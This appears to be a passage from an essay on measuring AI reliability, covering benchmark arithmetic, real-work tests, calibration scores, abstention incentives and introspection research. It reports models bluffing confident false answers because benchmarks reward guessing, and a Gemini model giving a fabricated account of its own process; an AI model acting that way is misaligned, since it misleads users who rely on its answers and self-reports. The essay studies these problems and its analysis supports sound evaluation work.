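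The best five models solved every family when they needed only one success in several attempts. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between that score and the strict one the *family reliability gap*, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. In Chomsky's terms, the models seem to have the competence but fail in performance. But some successes could be luck. A model that narrows the number of mugs to three, four or five and then guesses has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

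These questions make the models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because some model had already failed each of the original ones. The selection also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four human raters had answered correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The comparison is rough, since the human figure covers only the original questions, but the raters' score doesn't fit the idea that people always get easy questions right.

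*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this idea, calling it "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human abilities. The raters answered once, so there is no human score for getting 16 out of 16. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, people would get 16 out of 16 on only 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%, of the families. They probably weren't, so the true figure should be higher, but it is not necessarily 100%.

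The exam is therefore good evidence that the best models are inconsistent on simple questions, especially with images, but much weaker evidence that they are less consistent than people.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a system gets each answer right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that it gets *n* answers in a row right is

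*P* = *pⁿ*

If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting five answers all correct is 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, and the chance of getting 16 all correct is 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The best models averaged 85.8% on Humanity's First Exam, which asks for 16 correct answers. This matches the five-answer figure only by coincidence, and it is far above 61%, so the models' mistakes were not independent.

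Each model answered every question correctly in most families, and its wrong answers were concentrated in the rest. If about 3% of all answers were wrong, and all the wrong ones were in the 14% of families that the models failed, then about 21% of the answers in those families were wrong, or three or four out of 16.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test about changes to the land in four decades of satellite images, shows this clustering more directly. Each model answered 226 questions three times:

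| Model | Right 3 times | Right twice | Right once | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 9 | 9 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 59 | 24 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 48 | 52 | 84 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 88.8% of its attempts. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 158 of the 226 questions (0.888³) right all three times, but it got 193. It was either always right or always wrong on 213 questions, whereas the weakest models in the table were much less consistent.

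This limits what a user can learn by asking the same question again. If Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer each time to the 20 questions it never got right, 193 of the 213 answers it repeated three times would be correct. That is 91%, only slightly better than the 89% for a single attempt. Asking again can reveal occasional slips, but not a consistent misunderstanding, like that of an electrician who always connects a certain kind of switch the wrong way round.

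The same formula applies to a long job in which every step has to go right. A system that does each step correctly 95% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A system that gets each step right 97% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. To complete 20 steps without an error nine times out of ten, a system needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A system with a 5% error rate would therefore have to cut it to about 0.5%, although it would get nearly full marks on a test of single steps at either rate.

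In real jobs, a worker can often notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a system gets 95% of steps right on the first try, notices 80% of its mistakes and tries those steps once more. It then gets about 98.8% of steps right, and its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right rises from 36% to about 79%. So a system that notices its mistakes can be far more competent than one that doesn't, even if both do equally well on a test that allows no second tries.

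High reliability is also hard to demonstrate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed that a model should pass a benchmark only if it scores 100%, and that its reliability should be judged by the hardest benchmark it passes. The researchers revised existing benchmarks because one mistake in the answer key would prevent a model that was always right from getting a perfect score. Most of the revised sets have between 100 and 300 questions. But a system that fails 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 200 questions in a row right. If it failed that often on each step of a 20-step job, and one wrong step ruined the job, it would fail about a quarter of those jobs.

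### Tests on real work

A more direct way to measure competence is to give a system professional work and see whether it does the job as well as a professional. Three well-known tests of this kind differ in what they count as success.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with long experience in each occupation based the tasks on their own work, so a model might have to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan using the files provided. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good.

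The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model can score 50% while doing worse than the median expert. If graders prefer the model 30% of the time, the expert 50% of the time, and call the other 20% a tie, the model scores 50% although the expert wins more often.

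Newer results are harder to interpret. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, which left open whether the model met the standard of economically valuable work in the company's definition of AGI. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did. The gain shows progress but not how either model compares with a professional.

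GDPval leaves out most of the work that surrounds a task. The model gets a clear brief and delivers the work once, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client wants and revise the work after comments. Counting how often graders prefer the model's work also doesn't show how serious its mistakes are. Graders might prefer nine of a model's ten care plans to a nurse's, even though the tenth could contain a fatal dose.

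The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. Under the index's stricter rule, human evaluators compare the system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best system met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects.

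In the same autumn, the best model was almost level with experts on one test of real work and nearly useless on another. The systems tested were not identical, but most of the gap in results probably comes from the tests. GDPval's tasks were shorter and mostly called for documents. A Remote Labor Index project could require a working game or an animation, and one corrupted file could make the whole project unacceptable. The 2.5% figure describes models that are now long out of date. The index also leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team.

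Some newer tests of office work fall between these two. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. AA-AnalystAgent asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5%, if it was always right or always wrong on each question, and 91%, if every question was equally hard and its mistakes were independent. That range could describe either a mediocre analyst or a fairly good one.

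METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

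*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵝ*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the system's *50% time horizon*. A horizon of two hours means that the system is likely to succeed at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the system can work for two hours, and in fact it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

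A 50% success rate is a low standard for competence. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If *β* is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 73 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because that would require many more very short tasks.

GPT-5's successes also clustered in particular tasks. Its 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

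The longest horizons are very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure, because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

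The shorter horizons are also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the time people need. So a system whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

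The human times are a further source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, and a claim that a system can do "an eight-hour task" needs a wide margin of error.

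METR acknowledges that its tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The systems did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The people METR timed also had little background knowledge of each project, like a new employee in the first week. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

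Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is evidence against extending METR's curve to messy work. But the data don't cleanly measure what the systems can do, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may not yet hand over long ones.

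Epoch AI, a research institute, avoided that problem by choosing the tasks itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best models on Epoch's index of general capability. One institute's work is a narrow sample, and its standard is probably above the level of the median skilled adult in the Levels of AGI scale. Its employees also know from experience what their colleagues want from a report, so a capable new employee might fail the test on the first day and pass it a few months later.

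## Does a system know what it knows?

Every pharmacist sometimes gives a wrong answer, but a good one usually senses which of her answers are doubtful and looks them up before a customer acts on them. If a system were wrong just as often but equally sure of every answer, its users would have to check all of its answers or risk acting on a wrong one.

Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into three parts. Metacognitive *knowledge* is what a system knows about its own abilities, limits and habits. *Monitoring* means judging how a piece of thinking is going, and *control* means using that judgement to change what one does. They define ten abilities under these headings but give no tests for them. The definitions suggest tests like these:

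| Part | Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing one's limits | Ask the system to predict its score on 50 long multiplications, then set them |
| Knowledge | Knowing how one learns | Ask whether rules or worked examples will help it more with a new card game, then try both |
| Knowledge | Knowing what one remembers | Ask "Do you know the answer?" and, in another session, ask the question itself |
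| Knowledge | Knowing one's habits | Ask whether it gives way when a user disagrees, then have users disagree |
| Monitoring | Confidence | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right |
| Monitoring | Judging one's learning | Teach it 50 invented words and ask which ones it will get right later |
| Monitoring | Noticing errors | Put a wrong step into half of its finished calculations and ask which are faulty |
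| Monitoring | Recalling sources | Late in a long session, ask whether a fact came from the user, a document or its own guess |
| Control | Correcting errors | Return its answers for review and count both the repairs and the new mistakes |
| Control | Choosing how to learn | Let it request ten more examples and see whether it picks the rules it keeps getting wrong |

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, when Claude Haiku's farm in Turn Bench was bound to fail, the model identified its error but didn't correct it.

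Burnell and colleagues observe that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. A model can learn from the internet that language models are bad at long multiplication and repeat this about itself. But much of the online text about language models describes older ones, so the claim may not be true of the model repeating it. A tester therefore has to compare what a system writes about itself with what it can do.

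A simple way to check whether a system knows what it knows is to ask it, "Do you know the answer?" *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it did not know when the researchers added "Do you know the answer?" before the question. On another question, the same model said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its replies to the two kinds of question more consistent.

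### Measuring calibration

Confidence is the easiest part of metacognition to test, because the tester needs only the system's numerical confidence in each answer and an answer key. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right. It is 50% confident in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

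ECE = 0.60 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.06

The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

Brier = (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.202

Suppose a second system also gets 68 of the 100 questions right but is 68% confident every time. Its calibration error is zero, which is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218. That is worse than the first system's score because the second system's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If a user had time to check 40 answers, she could use the first system's confidence scores to find a group containing 20 of its 32 mistakes. With the second system, she would have to pick 40 at random and would find about 13.

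The first system's Brier score has two components. Being 90% confident instead of 80% adds 0.60 × 0.1², or 0.006, which a developer could remove by relabelling every 90% as 80%. The remaining 0.196 reflects how well the system separates good answers from bad. No relabelling would help the second system, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the system can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means it always can. The first system gets about 0.67 and the second 0.5.

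The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honest reporting. A system that is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports certainty. But the score depends on accuracy too, so a system that gets 99% of questions right can do very well by always reporting 99%. Comparing systems by their scores is therefore fair only if they answer the same questions.

### How well calibrated are language models?

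Research on this question in large language models largely began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the letters matched how often those answers were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

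Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer open-ended questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The answers it rated above 50% were more accurate than its answers overall. The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

Researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and coding problems it could solve, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects. It predicted a higher chance of success when given a relevant document or a useful hint.

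A model that predicts its own results well might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the models seemed to have a little knowledge specific to themselves.

Post-training seems to harm calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but a simple adjustment to their probabilities fixed most of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models.

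Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and published their plans before collecting the data. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s, and it would appear in anyone whose confidence changes too little with difficulty. If a hard test lowers a student's accuracy by 40 points but her confidence by only 15, she will be overconfident on it.

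A question's true difficulty is usually hard to measure, so Michael and colleagues wrote questions for which they could calculate it. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probability from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, the reasoning systems' average confidence of 53.5% nearly matched the true probability of 54.2%. The ordinary chat models guessed nearly as well, with a true probability of 52.8%, but their average confidence was 66.5%.

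*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some need spatial reasoning or exact calculation, and some ask for a particular word in a famous book. Others are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave its confidence. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

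| Test-taker | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. Flash-Lite scored about the same as a system that is certain of every answer and right 63% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that several leading models with higher accuracy were not better calibrated, and that training could bring a model of 4 billion parameters to a similar level of calibration. Calibration may even be easier for a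 small model, since one that knows no Maori can decline every question about the language, while one that knows some has to judge each question.

The best models in ConfidenceBench look as well calibrated as a person, but the person was a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's reported overall accuracy is 70.5%, but the reported scores on the four equal groups of questions average 66%. Some of the models' scores are doubtful too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, and most refusals on the book questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text. On the unknowable questions, many models reported 25% confidence but were right much more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were less plausible than the right one. All these models now have successors, and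 the study doesn't cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

A model can hold information about whether its answer is right and still report its confidence badly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated internal signal in several models that indicates whether an answer is right, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Reading this signal and pushing the output towards it made the stated confidence more accurate, so at least some of the error came from how the models reported their confidence.

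### Answering or declining to answer

Confidence is useful only if it affects what a system does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if it answers every question, however low its confidence.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question. GPT-4o, an old model by now, first had to answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and got 637 right. When it was then allowed to decline, it declined 566 questions, got 300 right and got 134 wrong. The less confident it had been the first time, the more likely it was to decline, and confidence predicted this much better than the difficulty of the question did.

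But GPT-4o was not very selective. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Answering 434 questions at random would have given about 276 right answers, only 24 fewer than it got. The probabilities it assigned to its answers separated right from wrong well, with an AUROC of 0.90. At that level, more than 90% of the 434 answers it was most confident about should have been right. So GPT-4o's probabilities were a good guide to its reliability, but it didn't use them well in choosing which questions to answer. The instructions may partly explain this, since they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

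Kumaran and colleagues also tried to change confidence directly in an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured its internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored answering over declining, and on 25 where it favored answering only weakly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two sets of activity while the model worked on 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, the model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down and 7.0% when they pushed it up.

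This is good evidence that something inside the model controls the choice, but it's less clear that it is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much the model favoured declining, so they may have isolated a general readiness to decline.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to decline whenever its confidence fell below a stated level, their first prompt had almost no effect until that level was above 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases they wrote, 13 made the model decline more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. A tester who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't follow such a rule.

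### Why guessing pays

Language models often give confident, plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to two stages of training. Three of its four authors work or worked at OpenAI.

In pre-training, a model learns which statements are likely. Grammar follows rules, so a model can learn it from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no rule. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart must produce some false ones. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text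 contains no errors.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two systems know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 right, and scores 70 with 30 false answers. Developers who want the higher score will prefer the second. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit.

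Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner requires. If a system's chance of being right is *q*, it can expect to score

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a required confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit their own formula.) With a penalty of 3, the honest system still scores 60, and the guesser scores 70 − 90, or −20.

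Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates the problem. It gave more false answers on the Omniscience test, but its score did not change. The test subtracts marks for errors, so the model must also have given enough extra right answers to offset them. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

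### Does penalising errors work?

Several experiments support the claim that rewards shape how often a model declines to answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model almost stopped declining when "I don't know" earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, but continued to decline some questions when "I don't know" earned 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

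These experiments test the effect of training rewards, whereas Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks. Developers want good benchmark scores, so benchmarks plausibly influence the rewards they use, but none of these studies measured how much.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which that year's leading models kept guessing despite warnings of severe penalties, as high as 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 10, or −9.1 points per question, while declining every question would score zero. This fits the view that training had made guessing a habit. It also means that rewriting benchmark instructions would achieve little until developers trained models to follow them.

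Wu and colleagues trained a model with the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty, changing the stated confidence level *t* from question to question, and found that the model ignored it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a routine step in the training method. The model attempts each question several times, and the method adjusts each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

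Suppose that two attempts in a group of four are wrong and two decline to answer. If *t* is 50%, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the adjustment turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If *t* is 90%, the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0, but the adjustment also turns these into −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns. The size of the penalty has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

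He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high values of *t* during training, so that a few huge penalties didn't dominate. A model with 4 billion parameters then responded to the required confidence level. As this level rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues hoped for this behaviour, but 81% accuracy still falls short of the required 90%.

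Too much reward for declining can prevent a model from learning. According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed scheme of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model decline so often early in training that every attempt in a group is a refusal. Learning then stops because all the attempts earn the same reward. The penalty rule gives the right incentive, but whether a model learns from it depends on details of the training.

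### Mistakes that the system doesn't doubt

The penalty rule depends on a system's confidence being accurate. The system in the earlier example was 90% confident in 60 answers but got only 48 of them right. If the examiner requires 75% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The system answers those 60 questions, declines the other 40, and scores 48 − 12 × 3 = 12 points, compared with −28 if it had answered everything. If the examiner requires 85%, the penalty rises to about 5.7 points. The system still answers the 60 questions, because its confidence is 90%, but it scores about −20, whereas declining all 100 would have scored 0.

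Confident mistakes are common. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026), a model's confidence scores on two large sets of factual questions were near zero for questions it didn't attempt but high for many of its wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model bluffs when it is unsure, but it doesn't help much with false answers that the model treats as certain. The system has to notice those errors by some other means.

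Michael and colleagues also tested whether models notice errors. They showed models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident on this test too, so they often failed to recognise false answers. These answers came from a dataset, however, and models may find it harder to spot their own mistakes.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a way to separate the effect of an answer's content on a model's confidence from the effect of its apparent author. The researchers show a model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer as the model's own reply and once with it in the user's message, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. A model that judged only the content would give the same number both times, but, as the title suggests, the apparent author affects the number.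 Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models overrated the plausibility of their own answers. Those models could not tell text they had written from text someone else had supplied, so they probably favoured the answers for their wording, not their source.

An easy remedy for this bias may be to have a model review its answer as if someone else had written it. People do something similar when they put a draft away for a week before rereading it. But a reviewer who shares the writer's false belief will still approve the mistake.

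Changing method may work better than trying again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten separate attempts it answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning system from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, so repeating the question would not have shown V3 the individual letters. Spelling the word out is an example of what Burnell and colleagues call control, provided that the system chooses to do it because it recognises that its usual method is unreliable. A system that spells out every word in every question has a good habit but is not showing control.

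A test of self-correction must count the right answers a system spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 questions right and then reviews all its answers. If it fixes 12 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 5 of the 70 right ones, it ends with 77 right. A system that changes its answers too readily might also fix 12 but spoil 15, and end with 67. The examiner should ask for the review without hinting that anything is wrong, because a system may treat a question such as "Are you sure?" as a sign that it has made a mistake. A system that reviews only its low-confidence answers will spoil fewer right ones, but it will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. In the calibration example, it would review the 40 answers it gave at 50% confidence and miss the 12 wrong answers it gave at 90%.

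## Can a system report on its own inner workings?

A tester can check a system's stated confidence against an answer key, but can't check most of its other statements about itself that way. If a user asks a language model how it wrote a poem, the model can draw on thousands of poets' accounts of their own work, and it will produce a fluent answer whether or not that answer reflects what happened inside it.

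Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a six-line poem about elephants, then listed the steps it had taken, including reading the poem aloud several times. It could not read aloud, but many human poets do, which is probably where the claim came from.

### The causal criterion

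Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The elephant story meets neither condition. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that accuracy alone isn't enough. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual kind of network for language, only because it learned the sentence in training.

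Comșa and Shanahan's example of a report that passes concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the network gives word *i* the score *zᵢ*, its probability is proportional to

exp(*zᵢ* / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A word that scores one point more than another is about 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only 1.9 times as likely at 1.5. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no direct access to this number. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked for it, the model usually denied having one. They then told it to write a sentence about elephants first and judge the temperature from that. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote of "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature had shaped the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer, so the authors count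 this as a minimal case of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a man who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected, because anyone else could have read it. They would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with equal effort. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which the hungry person knows about in a way that nobody else does.

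Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the elephant test on four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied the request. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, they judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures, and did no better than chance at either. These reports weren't accurate, so they would mostly fail the looser criterion too.

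Privileged access seems the right requirement for anyone who wants to use a system's reports about itself. If a second model can learn as much by reading the same text, there is no reason to ask the first. At a minimum, the system's internal state must affect the report, because a report that would be the same whatever was happening inside carries no information about it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

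A person can often predict her own behaviour better than an acquaintance can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the same is true of language models. For example, the researchers might ask a model what the second character of its reply would be if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. In a separate session, the researchers asked it to continue the phrase and checked its reply.

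Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until they were trained on 30,000 examples of it. Researchers then trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and compared the two on new sets of requests. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Extra training examples did little to improve the second model's accuracy, which levelled off at about 35%.

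Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's replies, with no questions about how it would behave. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

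The researchers suspect that the model simulates itself by starting to produce the reply internally and then reading off the second character, much as a person asked whether they would laugh at a joke might run through it in their head. That would explain why models couldn't predict the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a whole story is too long to simulate in one step. Self-simulation meets the causal criterion, but it isn't very useful, because one could give the model the request and read its reply.

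The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether a model would abandon its answer when asked "Are you sure?", a habit users might care about. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

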